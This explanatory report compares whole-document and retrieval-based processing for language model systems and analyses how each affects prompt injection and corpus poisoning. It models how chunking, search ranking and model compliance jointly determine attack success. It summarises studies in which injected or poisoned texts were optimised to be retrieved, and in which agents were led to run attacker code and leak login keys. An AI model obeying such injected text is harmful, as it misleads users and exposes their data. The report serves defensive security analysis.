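# Whole documents or retrieved passages: how the choice affects the security and accuracy of language model systems

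## Two ways to give a model a document

People use large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about documents that were not in the models' training data, such as a contract, a hospital's guidelines or last year's support tickets. The model can work from such a document only if the text is in its input, and a developer can put it there in two basic ways. Whole-context processing places the full text in one input. Retrieval-based processing cuts the text into pieces, searches for the ones that best match the question, and places only those few in the input. The second method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which a team at Facebook AI Research (now Meta) introduced in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

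Documents can contain hostile text, and whether it reaches the model depends on whether the system supplies whole documents or retrieved passages. The two methods also lead to different errors, because a search can leave out the passage that holds the answer, while a model given a very long input can overlook it.

### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text as tokens, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. A token is around four characters for common OpenAI models (Microsoft, 2025). The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at one time. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, everything in a request counts toward that limit: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, descriptions of any tools the model can use, and the answer itself.

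Most single documents now fit in a model's context window. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 200,000 for some older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for its flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million-token window holds about 2,500 pages.

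For example, a supplier might insert a hostile passage of 200 tokens into a 12,000-token contract, which is about 30 pages long. This injected text tells any AI system summarising the contract to describe its liability terms as standard. It is about as long as a substantial paragraph and makes up less than 2% of the contract. The whole contract would fill little more than 1% of a million-token context window, so it doesn't need to be split up to fit.

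### Reading the whole text

In whole-context processing, the software extracts the text of the contract, joins it to the developer's instructions and the user's question, and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens. No step ranks or selects passages, so any injected text in the contract reaches the model complete and in its original place.

The exception is truncation, where the software drops part of the text to stay within the limit. Anthropic's API rejects an over-long input with an error instead of truncating it. Chat interfaces such as claude.ai, however, may remove the oldest text first, so a document from the start of a long conversation can eventually drop out of the context window. Anthropic also offers developers compaction, which summarises the earlier parts of a conversation and may not preserve an injected passage word for word.

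### Reading in pieces

Retrieval-based processing starts before anyone asks a question. The software cuts each document into chunks, often of a fixed number of tokens and with some overlap, so that the last tokens of one chunk are also the first tokens of the next. Microsoft recommends starting with chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128. With those settings, each chunk begins 384 tokens after the previous one, and the contract is split into 31 chunks.

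One reason to cut a document into pieces is that the next component, the embedding model, also has an input limit. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Microsoft gives the example of text-embedding-ada-002, which accepts at most 8,191 tokens, too few for the whole contract. Cutting can also help with a text that would fit. According to Microsoft, a single vector may poorly represent a page on many different subjects, and smaller pieces can give better search results. But Mu and colleagues warn that very small chunks can break up the meaning of a passage.

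The system stores the vectors in an index. When a user asks about liability, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the software looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

where q is the vector of the question and c that of a chunk. The value runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Many systems combine this with a keyword search, which favours chunks that share exact terms with the question.

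The search produces a rough ranking. A reranker then compares the best candidates with the question more carefully and reorders them. The software passes the k highest-ranked chunks (the top-k) to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline like this, in which the reranker received ten candidates and passed on five. Five chunks of the contract come to at most 2,560 tokens, about a fifth of the text. They may cover less because neighbouring chunks overlap, so five in a row cover only 2,048 tokens of the contract.

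The fraction depends heavily on the settings, which differ between products. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations* gives defaults of 1,024 tokens per chunk and 256 of overlap, which would split the contract into 16 chunks. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a service that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, describes chunks of 800 tokens, an overlap of 400, and up to 20 chunks passed on. Those settings would split the contract into 29 chunks. If the contract is the only document in the index and the system passes on 20 chunks, the model receives at least 8,400 of the 12,000 tokens. Retrieval from one short document can therefore come close to reading it whole, but 20 chunks would cover only a small part of an index of a thousand contracts.

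The OpenAI service also rewrites the user's question to suit the search, and splits a complicated question into several searches that run in parallel. The system therefore compares the chunks with something slightly different from what the user typed, which makes it harder to predict which chunks a question will retrieve.

### Hostile text and who chooses it

Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as material. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in a document, a web page or a log. The contract is an example of indirect injection. Retrieval-based systems automatically insert retrieved chunks into the input, and the model may treat them as trusted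 context. A contract supplied whole poses the same problem, because its hostile sentences share one input with the developer's legitimate instructions.

Corpus poisoning means adding false or hostile passages to a searchable collection in order to change the system's answers. A poisoned passage may contain an injected instruction or simply false information, such as a forged policy notice with the wrong payment deadline. According to Mu and colleagues, the passage must meet two conditions. It must resemble the target question closely enough for the search to place it in the top-k, and once in the input it must mislead the model into giving the answer the attacker wants, even if that answer contradicts what the model learned in training. The attacker must be able to add text to the collection but does not need access to the model's parameters.

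The two ways of reading differ in who decides what text the model gets. In a whole-context system, a purchasing manager who opens the contract chooses that document and gives the model all of it, including the 200 injected tokens, whatever the question is. The attacker has to get this manager to open this file, because otherwise the model never reads the injected text.

When a system searches a collection, the user supplies only the question, and the ranking determines which text the model receives. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore try to influence the answer. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers publishing a web page that the system indexes or submitting text through a legitimate channel, such as a product review or a support ticket. The text may be in place long before anyone asks the relevant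 question, and a single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *SearchInject* that publishers can influence answers this way without any authority over the application.

Email is an obvious way in for attackers, since strangers can write to almost any inbox. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that let attackers use a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

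In a middle case, the manager uploads only the contract, and the software splits it into chunks and searches them. The manager has still chosen the document, and the search ranks the chunk with the injected text only against other chunks of the same contract. If the company has indexed ten thousand contracts, that chunk is ranked against far more chunks and is less likely to be retrieved, but it could affect any employee who asks about liability terms. Even if the passage reaches only 1% of 50,000 answers, it reaches 500 of them.

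### Three conditions for a successful attack

For one question and one injected passage, an attack on a retrieval-based system has to get through three steps. The passage must survive the cut, which means that it lies complete in at least one chunk. The search and the reranker must select such a chunk. Then the model must obey the passage. In symbols,

attack success = P(survives the cut) × P(selected, given that it survives) × P(obeyed, given delivery).

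An injection is delivered if its text reaches the model's input intact, and the probability of this is the product of the first two factors. The last factor is the compliance rate, the share of delivered injections that the model follows. The product of all the factors is the attack success rate, the share of all attempted attacks, including those never delivered, that achieve the attacker's aim.

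In whole-context processing, the first two factors are 1 unless the software truncates the text, so the attack success rate equals the compliance rate. Retrieval can make it much lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passage stays intact nine times in ten when the document is split, that the search then selects it one time in five, and that the model complies half the time when it receives the passage. The attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 if the model has the same compliance rate but reads the whole contract containing the passage.

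That comparison assumes that the model complies with injected text at the same rate in a 12,000-token input as in a 2,560-token one, but the rate may well differ. The possible cause is dilution, meaning that a passage has less effect when more text surrounds it. In a long input, dilution might weaken the injected text, but it might equally weaken the developer's instruction to ignore such text, which would raise the compliance rate.

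Yin and colleagues studied a similar chain, using injections in product descriptions written to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. For each attack, they recorded whether the search included the altered description in its ten candidates, whether the reranker placed it among the five that went to the model, and whether the product appeared in the answer. An attack succeeds only if all three happen. Their pipeline keeps each product description whole, so an injection cannot be broken up by splitting the text. Their first two measures both cover the selection step, one for the search and one for the reranker.

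A frozen-context test places the attacked document directly in the model's input and skips the search, so it can measure only compliance. An end-to-end test puts the attacked document into the index, where it must get through every stage of the real system.

The rate at which a search retrieves hostile pages can be very different from the rate at which attacks succeed. Zhou and colleagues built a filter for search results and found that, before they switched it on, a standard keyword search placed their hostile pages in the first ten results 94% of the time. In a separate follow-up, they took 104 cases in which the hostile page was among the five sources given to the model, and could not confirm that either of two small models carried out the injected task in any of them. This is weak evidence that the models were safe, since four cases in each condition remained unresolved and the researchers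 fixed their automated checks only after looking at preliminary labels. Still, the 94% would have been a badly wrong estimate of the attack success rate.

The formula also assumes that the injected text works only when it is complete. This is reasonable for a 200-token passage whose sentences depend on each other, but much less so for a passage with one short operative command, which may work even as a fragment. An adaptive attacker, who knows the system and adjusts the attack to it, has good reason to write the second kind of passage, so the first factor underestimates the danger from such an attacker.

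## How cutting a document can break injected text

The software that splits the supplier's contract into chunks doesn't look for attacks, but it can split one by accident. If a chunk reaches its token limit partway through the 200 injected tokens, it ends with the first part of the instruction, and the next chunk may contain only the rest. How often this happens depends on the length of the injected passage, the chunk size and the overlap between chunks.

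### The chance that a passage stays whole

Let L be the length of the injected text, C the chunk size and O the overlap, all in tokens. A passage lies whole inside a chunk if it starts at the chunk's first token, or at any later token that leaves room for all L tokens before the chunk ends. Each chunk therefore offers C − L + 1 suitable starting positions. A new chunk begins every C − O tokens. If the passage is equally likely to start anywhere, and we ignore the two ends of the document, the chance that at least one chunk contains all of it is

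P(survives the cut) = min(1, (C − L + 1) / (C − O)), for L ≤ C.

A passage longer than a chunk can't fit in one, so for L > C the chance that it stays whole is zero. A passage no longer than the overlap always stays whole, because if one chunk cuts it off, the next chunk starts early enough to include all of it.

With the settings that Microsoft recommends, 512 tokens per chunk and an overlap of 128, the 200-token passage stays whole in at least one chunk with probability 313/384, or 0.82. Without the overlap, the probability falls to 313/512, or 0.61, and with 256-token chunks and no overlap, it is 57/256, or 0.22. These calculations ignore the ends of the document, which makes little difference in one as long as the contract. Under Microsoft's settings, 9,671 of the 11,801 possible starting positions there leave the passage whole, or 0.82.

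Several products use larger chunks. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists some of their defaults, including 1,024-token chunks with a 200-token overlap for LlamaIndex, a software library for building retrieval systems. The table applies the formula to these settings and some smaller ones, for the 200-token passage and for a 50-token passage, about the length of one long sentence.

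| Chunk size | Overlap | Where these settings come from | 200-token passage survives | 50-token passage survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | Example | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 32 | Example | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0 | Example | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 128 | Microsoft's recommendation | 0.82 | 1 |
| 800 | 400 | OpenAI's file search for Assistants | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 200 | LlamaIndex default | 1 | 1 |
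| 1,024 | 256 | Google Cloud default | 1 | 1 |

Under the last three settings, cutting never breaks the 200-token passage and may even duplicate it. The fraction in the formula, before the cap at 1, is the average number of chunks that contain the whole passage. For OpenAI's settings this is 601/400, or about 1.5, so roughly half of all positions put two complete copies in the index, and the search can find either.

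The formula gives an average over positions. For a given file and settings, the passage either survives every time the software indexes the file or never does. But if someone adds a paragraph near the start of the contract, every later cut moves relative to the text, and a passage that was broken before may now be whole. An attacker who knows the settings can also choose a position that avoids the cuts, so the average underestimates that attacker's chance of keeping the passage whole.

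### Where real software cuts

Many systems avoid cutting in the middle of a sentence. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes software that first breaks documents into sentences and then fills each chunk with whole ones. This method can't split a one-sentence injection as long as the sentence fits in a chunk.

A longer passage gains much less. Suppose that the 200 tokens consist of eight sentences of 25 tokens each, and that chunks hold up to 512 tokens with no overlap. When the limit falls inside the passage, the software moves the cut back to the end of the last complete sentence. This keeps the passage whole only if the limit fell within its first sentence, because all of it then moves to the next chunk. The chance that the passage stays whole rises from 0.61 to roughly 0.65.

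Cutting at section boundaries affects injected passages more unevenly. If the software splits the contract at its numbered clauses, a passage within one clause stays whole as long as that clause fits in a chunk. A passage that runs across a clause heading is split however large the chunks are.

The text that a system searches may also differ from the text it gives the model. The medical study tested a method called small2big, which searches short segments but returns a longer one around each match. The searched segments were 128 tokens long, too short to hold the 200-token passage, but the returned segments were 256 tokens long and could hold it. For such systems, C in the formula should be the length of the text that the model receives.

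Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) made an early measurement of these effects in *Neural Exec*. They used an algorithm to search for strings that make a model carry out an accompanying instruction, then tested whether the injected text could get through a retrieval pipeline. For each string and setting, they ran 500 trials in which they placed the text at a random point in a paragraph relevant to the user's question, mixed that paragraph with others, and ran the result through a common splitter and an embedding search. An attack counted as successful only if the search selected the full injected text, so it failed if the splitter broke up the text or the search left it out.

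With chunks of 500 characters, or about 125 tokens, the optimised texts were delivered 80% of the time on average, so at least 80% of them must have stayed intact when the documents were split. Smaller chunks broke more of the texts. They also contained less of the relevant paragraph around the injected text, which made them harder for the search to find.

The survival formula would have predicted a lower figure. For a text of 180 characters, about as long as an example in the paper, it gives (500 − 180 + 1)/500, or 0.64, without overlap. One likely reason for the difference is that most splitters prefer to cut at line breaks, and the researchers designed their texts without any. Any overlap between the chunks would also have raised the survival rate. Handwritten attacks of the time often ran over several lines and did worse in the same test, mainly because the splitter separated those lines.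 The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate survival, depending on how the layout of the injected text fits the splitter's rules.

Pasquini and colleagues described 500 characters as the usual default passage length in 2024. The product settings in the table are about four to eight times as large, so they would probably break far fewer of the same injected texts.

### When fragments still work

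Many poisoned documents don't need to stay whole, and experiments with them give a very different picture of what cutting does.

Chen and colleagues added 40 or 60 poisoned documents to collections of 500,000 to two million Wikipedia documents. The poisoned documents on each topic promoted the same bad advice, such as using payday loans to manage debt. An attack succeeded if the system's answer adopted the claim and recommended what the attacker was promoting. The researchers first indexed every document whole. They then rebuilt the index with 512-token chunks and a 128-token overlap, following Microsoft's recommendation.

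Chunking did not reduce the attack success rate in any of the six combinations of collection size and number of poisoned documents. The rate rose in all six, but only by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points, which is small enough to treat as no change. With 40 poisoned documents among two million, for example, it went from 29.49% to 29.74%.

The length of the texts explains much of this result. A few of the poisoned documents were broad overviews of an estimated 430 to 500 tokens, which fit in one 512-token chunk. The others, 38 of the 40 or 56 of the 60, covered narrower questions and were 580 to 650 tokens long. Because they were longer than a chunk, under the survival formula they had no chance of staying whole. But each was a separate document, so its first chunk started at its first word and held about 79% to 88% of the text. The second chunk repeated the last 128 tokens of the first and added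 the rest.

So the cut left one nearly complete text and one shorter piece. Because these documents repeatedly mention what they promote, either piece could still influence the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the overlap kept the claim connected to its supporting evidence, and that the extra chunks may have given the search more to find. Cutting could do more damage to a 200-token instruction in the middle of a 12,000-token contract. The cuts are made without regard to where the instruction starts, so one may split it, and the second half may mean little without the first.

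The same distinction helps explain a null result in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026), which tested 432 configurations and found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, or between overlaps of 64 and 100. The poisoned documents were single paragraphs, which would normally fit in one chunk under any of these settings. For a 200-token passage at a random position in a long document, the formula gives 0.70 with the smallest chunks and overlap tested and 0.85 with the largest. Chunk settings could therefore still matter for passages hidden in long documents.

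Cutting a document into chunks can weaken an attack that relies on the whole length of a poisoned text. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing attacks, which succeeded 84% to 96% of the time when the system indexed documents whole and used no reranker. With both chunking and reranking, the success rates fell to between 12% and 37%. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from chunking and how much from reranking. The chunks were also very small, between 128 and 512 characters, or roughly 32 to 128 tokens.

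Nie and colleagues then wrote poisoned texts in which each part makes sense and supports the false answer on its own. These texts succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline. When they left out the part of their method that prepares a text for cuts in unexpected places, success with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 61%, which is better evidence that the cuts themselves matter. *Confundo* (2026), another study of poisoning, found a similar contrast. Some older attacks did better with larger chunks, while the study's own attack, designed for practical systems, did slightly worse.

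An instruction that needs all its parts may still be reassembled after a cut. Its two halves are in neighbouring chunks, often about the same subject, so the search may select both. If the chunks don't overlap and the software presents them in their original order, the model's input contains the whole passage. If they overlap, some words appear twice, and a system that orders chunks by rank may put the second half first.

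Some models can follow an instruction even when other text separates its parts. In one experiment, *Divide and Inject* (2026) put the two halves of an instruction in separate tool outputs. The attack succeeded in 41% to 48% of attempts on average across seven models, depending on how much other text the outputs contained. The success rate reached 78% for GPT-5.1 but was zero for GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers wrote these texts so that a model would put the halves together, and a passage that a splitter breaks by accident would probably succeed less often. Still, the survival formula counts every broken passage as a failure, so it understates the risk when a system gives the model many chunks from the same document.

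### Overlap protects evidence and injected text alike

Developers use overlap because cuts also damage legitimate text. If a liability clause sets a cap in one sentence and an exception in the next, a cut between them can leave the model with the cap alone. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error. The study split texts into non-overlapping chunks of 80 to 140 tokens and recorded, before any search, whether the correct answer had survived the split. By the formula for injected text, a 30-token sentence containing the answer would stay whole with probability 0.64 in 80-token chunks and 0.79 in 140-token chunks.

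*Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used Indian government regulations to measure how well the five highest-ranked chunks covered the evidence needed for an answer. With 256-token chunks, an overlap of 32 tokens raised coverage from about 0.87 to 0.90. By the formula, the same overlap raises the chance that a 50-token passage stays whole from 0.81 to 0.92, whether the passage is a payment deadline or an attacker's command. For the 200-token injection, the chance rises only from 0.22 to 0.25.

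An overlap of 64 gave worse results than 32 at every chunk size, although a longer overlap can only improve a passage's chance of staying whole. The loss must have come from the search, perhaps because near-identical chunks took up several of the five places in the results. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) found that overlap raised the indexing cost with no measurable benefit. A developer might therefore drop the overlap to save money and unintentionally break more injected text.

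Relying on chunking to break injected text would be a weak defence, because a splitter cuts text by length and layout, whether or not it is hostile. Chunks of 256 tokens without overlap break 78% of 200-token injections, but they also break 19% of 50-token passages of evidence. An attacker who shortens the injection to 50 tokens raises its chance of survival to 81%, the same as the evidence. With larger chunks, more of both survive. Going from 256 to 512 tokens, again without overlap, raises the survival rate of 50-token passages of evidence from 81% to 90% and that of 200-token injections from 22% to 61%.

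A low chance that any one injection stays whole also gives little protection to a large collection. If a supplier has five contracts in the index, each with a 200-token injection at an independent random position, the chance that at least one injection stays whole when the contracts are cut into 256-token chunks without overlap is 1 − (1 − 57/256)⁵, or about 0.72.

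## Whether the search selects the injected text

An injected passage that stays intact when the document is split into chunks reaches the model only if the search selects the chunk that contains it. In the contract example, the software makes 31 chunks and passes five to the model. If the search chose chunks at random, a chunk with the intact passage would be among the five with probability 5/31, or about 16%. The passage stays intact 82% of the time under the same settings, so the model would receive it intact with probability 0.82 × 0.16, or about 13%.

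A real search selects chunks by their content, so it picks some more often than others. The average selection probability is still 5/31, because every question fills five places from the same 31 chunks. The search may pick a chunk on a popular subject nearly every time and a chunk of bank details almost never. The attacker's real chance can therefore be far above or below 13%, depending on which chunk contains the passage and what people ask.

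The baseline also depends on the product. The OpenAI service described earlier passed on up to 20 of the contract's 29 chunks, and at about half of all positions, two chunks each contained the complete passage. Averaged over all positions, a random choice of 20 chunks would include the passage about 80% of the time. An index of ten thousand contracts of this length would hold 310,000 chunks, and the chance of randomly selecting an intact passage would be 1 in 62,000.

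### How a search scores a chunk

The standard formula for scoring a chunk in a keyword search, BM25, is

score(q, c) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, c) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, c) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |c| / m)].

The sum runs over the words t in the question. f(t, c) is the number of times t occurs in chunk c, |c| is the chunk's length, and m is the average chunk length. IDF(t) is a weight that gives rarer words more influence, and k₁ and b are constants that the developer sets.

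Injected words that don't occur in the question add nothing to this score, and they take up space. A 512-token chunk that contains 200 tokens of instruction has room for only 312 tokens of the contract. If that reduces the chunk's uses of the word "liability" from eight to five, the word's contribution falls by only 7%, with k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, and chunks of equal length, because each repetition adds less than the one before. But if the instruction displaces the chunk's only use of a rarer word from the question, such as "indemnity", the chunk loses that word's entire contribution.

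A vector search compares the question with a single vector for the whole chunk, so every part of the chunk affects the score. As a rough model, the chunk's vector is the average of the vectors of its parts, weighted by length. If the 312 tokens of liability terms have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and the instruction has a similarity of 0.1 to both the question and the liability terms, the whole chunk has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the question. The search selects the five highest-scoring chunks, so it selects this one if the fifth-best of the others scores below 0.70.

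Yin and colleagues observed this effect in product search. Adding a blunt instruction to a low-ranked description pushed it out of the ten candidates about half the time with keyword search and a third of the time with vector search.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, separated the effect of the instruction from that of the text around it. For each of 623 questions from two scientific and medical collections, they added five documents that contained the question, with or without an instruction. They measured only what the search returned. With a small modern embedding model, the documents without an instruction reached the top ten for every question. Those with an instruction reached it for every question in one collection and for 98.8% in the other. In the second collection, the instruction pushed the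 planted documents down the ranking, and some relevant documents regained their places. A close match to the question can therefore almost completely outweigh an unrelated instruction.

The same study gives no sign that a search penalises hostile text as such. Using an older vector method, Sung and colleagues replaced the instruction with snippets from genuine documents on other subjects, and the planted documents did worse than they had with the instruction. The search favours text that matches the question, so a harmless digression can reduce a chunk's chance of being selected as much as an attack does.

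### How the question changes the odds

Suppose the supplier has put the 200-token instruction in the middle of the liability clause, and the purchasing manager asks what the maximum liability is. Few other chunks discuss liability, so the search will almost certainly select this one, and the chance that the model receives the instruction rises from 13% to nearly 82%. If the manager asks about delivery dates instead, chunks about delivery will probably take all five places, and the model will not receive the instruction.

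This pattern often helps the attacker without extra effort. Someone who wants to distort answers about liability has to mention liability in the instruction, and those words help the chunk match questions about liability. An instruction with a general aim, such as sending the user's contacts to a stranger, gets no such help from its wording, so its retrieval depends on the legitimate text around it.

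A request to summarise the whole contract gives the search no particular subject to look for. If the system runs its usual search, the scores will probably be close together, and a chunk that mentions summaries may score highest. The injected text in the example is addressed to any AI system that summarises the contract, so it could match the request better than any genuine clause. Five chunks are also too few for a good summary of 30 pages, so a system designed for the task would give the model every chunk, perhaps in several batches. Selection would then filter out nothing, and the injected passage would reach the model whole 82% of the time and in pieces otherwise.

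More searches also give the injected text more chances to be selected. If ten employees ask about ten unrelated subjects, and we again treat each choice as blind, at least one search selects an intact passage with probability 1 − (26/31)¹⁰, or 0.83. If we include the chance that the passage survived the cut, the probability that it reaches the model at least once is 0.68. The same applies when an AI agent searches repeatedly within a single task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that each new search is another opportunity to encounter injected content. Three blind and independent searches would raise the chance of selecting an intact passage from 16% to 41%. But follow-up searches usually stay close to the original subject, so the real increase may be smaller.

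### Early tests of complete systems

In 2024, most research on manipulating search results examined only the ranking. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) traced the effect of planted documents through to the answer. They took 119 questions with short, known answers and built an index from 119 honest documents that answered them and 3,000 unrelated ones. For each question, they added a document with a false answer. Their standard system gave six chunks to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and answered 75% of the questions correctly without an attack.

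A false document not tailored to the search made the system give the false answer 19% of the time, and both the true and false versions another 18% of the time. The researchers then applied published methods for raising a document's rank. By their summary, most attacks succeeded around 40% of the time, or up to 60% if answers with both versions count. Two of the methods did about as well as the untailored document or worse.

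A higher rank did not reliably make an attack succeed. In one configuration, the system passed twelve chunks to GPT-4. Planted documents that included the user's question supplied an average of 3.9 of those chunks, and the system gave the false answer 32% of the time. Documents that a language model had rewritten to promote the false answer supplied an average of only 2.7, the fewest of any attack, but succeeded 43% of the time. Once a false claim is in the input, its wording and the legitimate text beside it seem to matter more than the number of chunks that contain it.

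Honest text on the same subject weakened the attack considerably. In a follow-up with 20 questions, six false documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one honest document and about 45% of the time against four. Passing on fewer chunks made the system more vulnerable because the false documents ranked high, so a shorter list tended to drop the honest ones. But if an instruction is hidden in an otherwise ordinary contract, a shorter list would usually make it less likely to reach the model.

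These planted documents were about the user's question, so the search was likely to find them. Even the plain ones supplied nearly two of the six chunks. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often a search picks up an instruction unrelated to the question. The models it tested are also several generations old.

### Attackers who write for the search

Chang and colleagues tested that kind of instruction in a study published in January 2026 and presented at the USENIX Security conference that year. They used 11 public datasets for testing search, on subjects from finance to scientific abstracts, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions from each dataset, and for each question they inserted into the collection a single text that told the model to ignore all other information and answer "Yes". They then checked whether a vector search ranked the text among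 the first five results.

The bare instruction never got there in any of the 11 datasets. Honest documents on the subject of the question always scored higher.

The researchers then added a short string of words to the instruction. An automated search had chosen these words to bring the whole text closer to the question. With five to ten added tokens, the text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the datasets. The method was less effective on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, where it typically succeeded more than 80% of the time with around 15 tokens. Putting the user's question in front of the instruction was much less effective, succeeding about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

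The size of the collection made no visible difference. The failures had more to do with what Chang and colleagues call corpus competition, the similarity between the question and the fifth-best honest document. It averaged 0.64 in a medical collection where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, it was about 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The same should be true of a company's contracts. In an index of ten thousand contracts, a general question about liability terms may have thousands of close matches, and the injected chunk has to rank above many of them. A question that names the supplier has only a few close matches, so the other 9,999 contracts offer little protection.

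The method needs less access than earlier attacks of this type. The attacker must be able to add one item to the collection, send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, and must have a good idea of what the user will ask. The attacker doesn't need to see the other documents. Preparing a text for one question took up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's service.

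The attack works much better when the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses. On a set of financial questions, the injected text reached the top five search results 90% to 100% of the time with each of eight embedding models when the researchers had prepared it on the same model. With OpenAI's model, texts prepared on the other seven reached the top five at most 30% of the time. However, texts prepared on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across all eight. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret gives a developer some protection, but an attacker can guess from a short list of popular services.

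To see what happened after selection, the researchers put malicious emails into a real email archive and had AI agents answer ten common questions from it. The agents often reworded the question before searching. This weakened the simpler attack, which relied on the user's original wording and reached the top five results only 56% of the time in one task. The optimised emails reached the top five in nearly every case. In a system of several cooperating agents that used GPT-4o, the best version of the attack led the system to run the attacker's program and send out private login keys in 80% of runs. When a single GPT-4o agent did the same task, the search found the email every time, but the agent ran the program in only 2% of runs, so nearly all of the protection came from the model's refusal to comply.

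The study's design limits how far its results apply to documents like the contract. Each inserted text was a separate item in the collection, so the bare instruction had no legitimate text around it that could match a query. In a liability clause, the same instruction would share its chunk with 312 tokens of relevant terms, so the finding that the search never selected it wouldn't apply. The researchers also tested only vector search, without a keyword component or a reranker, and many real systems have one or both.

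### Searches that combine words and vectors

A hybrid search could be harder to manipulate, since a text that an attacker has tuned for vector similarity may share few words with the question. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this with a common way of combining the two scores,

score(q, c) = α × v(q, c) + (1 − α) × b(q, c),

where v is the vector score and b the BM25 score, both rescaled for each question to run from 0 to 1, and α is the weight of the vector part. Each attack used two planted documents, and it counted as a success at this stage only if both reached the top five. In a collection of about 68,000 posts on computer security, vector search alone retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, or 38%. With the keyword score included, at any of three weights, it retrieved both in none of the 50.

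That result holds only under narrow conditions. When Thornton tuned the documents for both scores at once, hybrid search retrieved the pair in all 25 trials, although the sample had only 2,000 posts and so there was less competition. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid search retrieved the pair every time even when the attack had targeted only the vector score. Thornton reports lower success rates for these attacks only because he also requires the documents to stay out of the results for unrelated questions. That requirement matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it doesn't affect whether the text reaches the model. The study is by one independent researcher and uses small samples, so it supports hybrid search as an obstacle to one kind of attack, not as a general defence.

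### How far selection protects a system

Selection is a barrier to a careless attacker who adds a general-purpose instruction to a large collection as a separate document. The evidence from Chang and colleagues suggests that an ordinary vector search will almost never return such a text for a question on another subject. The search is much more likely to return the instruction if the attacker hides it in a useful document, because people search for the document's honest content and the instruction comes with it.

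An attacker who prepares for the search can get injected text selected fairly easily, even without knowing the exact question. For each of 162 longer questions, Sung and colleagues planted five documents that contained only two of the question's significant words, picked at random. A hybrid search returned at least one of the five in its top ten results for 39.5% of the questions, and for 89.5% when the documents contained four of the words. When Chang and colleagues reworded the users' questions, their attack lost less than 10% of its retrieval rate on most datasets, and it recovered fully once they had prepared it for several wordings. An attacker who knows what users are likely to ask about can therefore get text retrieved for many of their questions, especially since employees at many companies ask about the same few things, such as payment terms or expenses.

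For a developer, the kind of question matters at least as much as the kind of attacker. Selecting passages by search gives substantial protection to a support tool that answers narrow questions from a large collection with good coverage, because injected text must outrank legitimate passages to reach the model. It gives almost no protection to a tool that summarises uploaded contracts, so the developer of such a tool should assume that injected text will reach the model.

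## Whether a long document weakens injected text or the defences against it

When the purchasing manager's software gives the model the whole contract, the model always receives the injected text, so the attack's success depends only on the compliance rate. The 200 injected tokens make up 1.7% of the 12,000-token contract. They would make up nearly 8% of the input if a search had retrieved the same passage as one of five chunks. People who expect this difference to matter often call the effect dilution, but they use the word both for the claim that a long document weakens the injected text and for the claim that it weakens the defences against it.

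The first claim is that the model overlooks a short injected command in a long document, which would make long documents safer. The second is that the model loses track of the developer's warning not to follow instructions in documents, which would make long documents more dangerous.

A longer document can weaken the injected text, the defence, or both. To tell these effects apart, we can measure how often a model obeys the injected text at two document lengths, with and without the defence. The undefended model will obey less often in the longer document if the injected text is weaker there, and the gap between the defended and undefended models will narrow if the defence is weaker.

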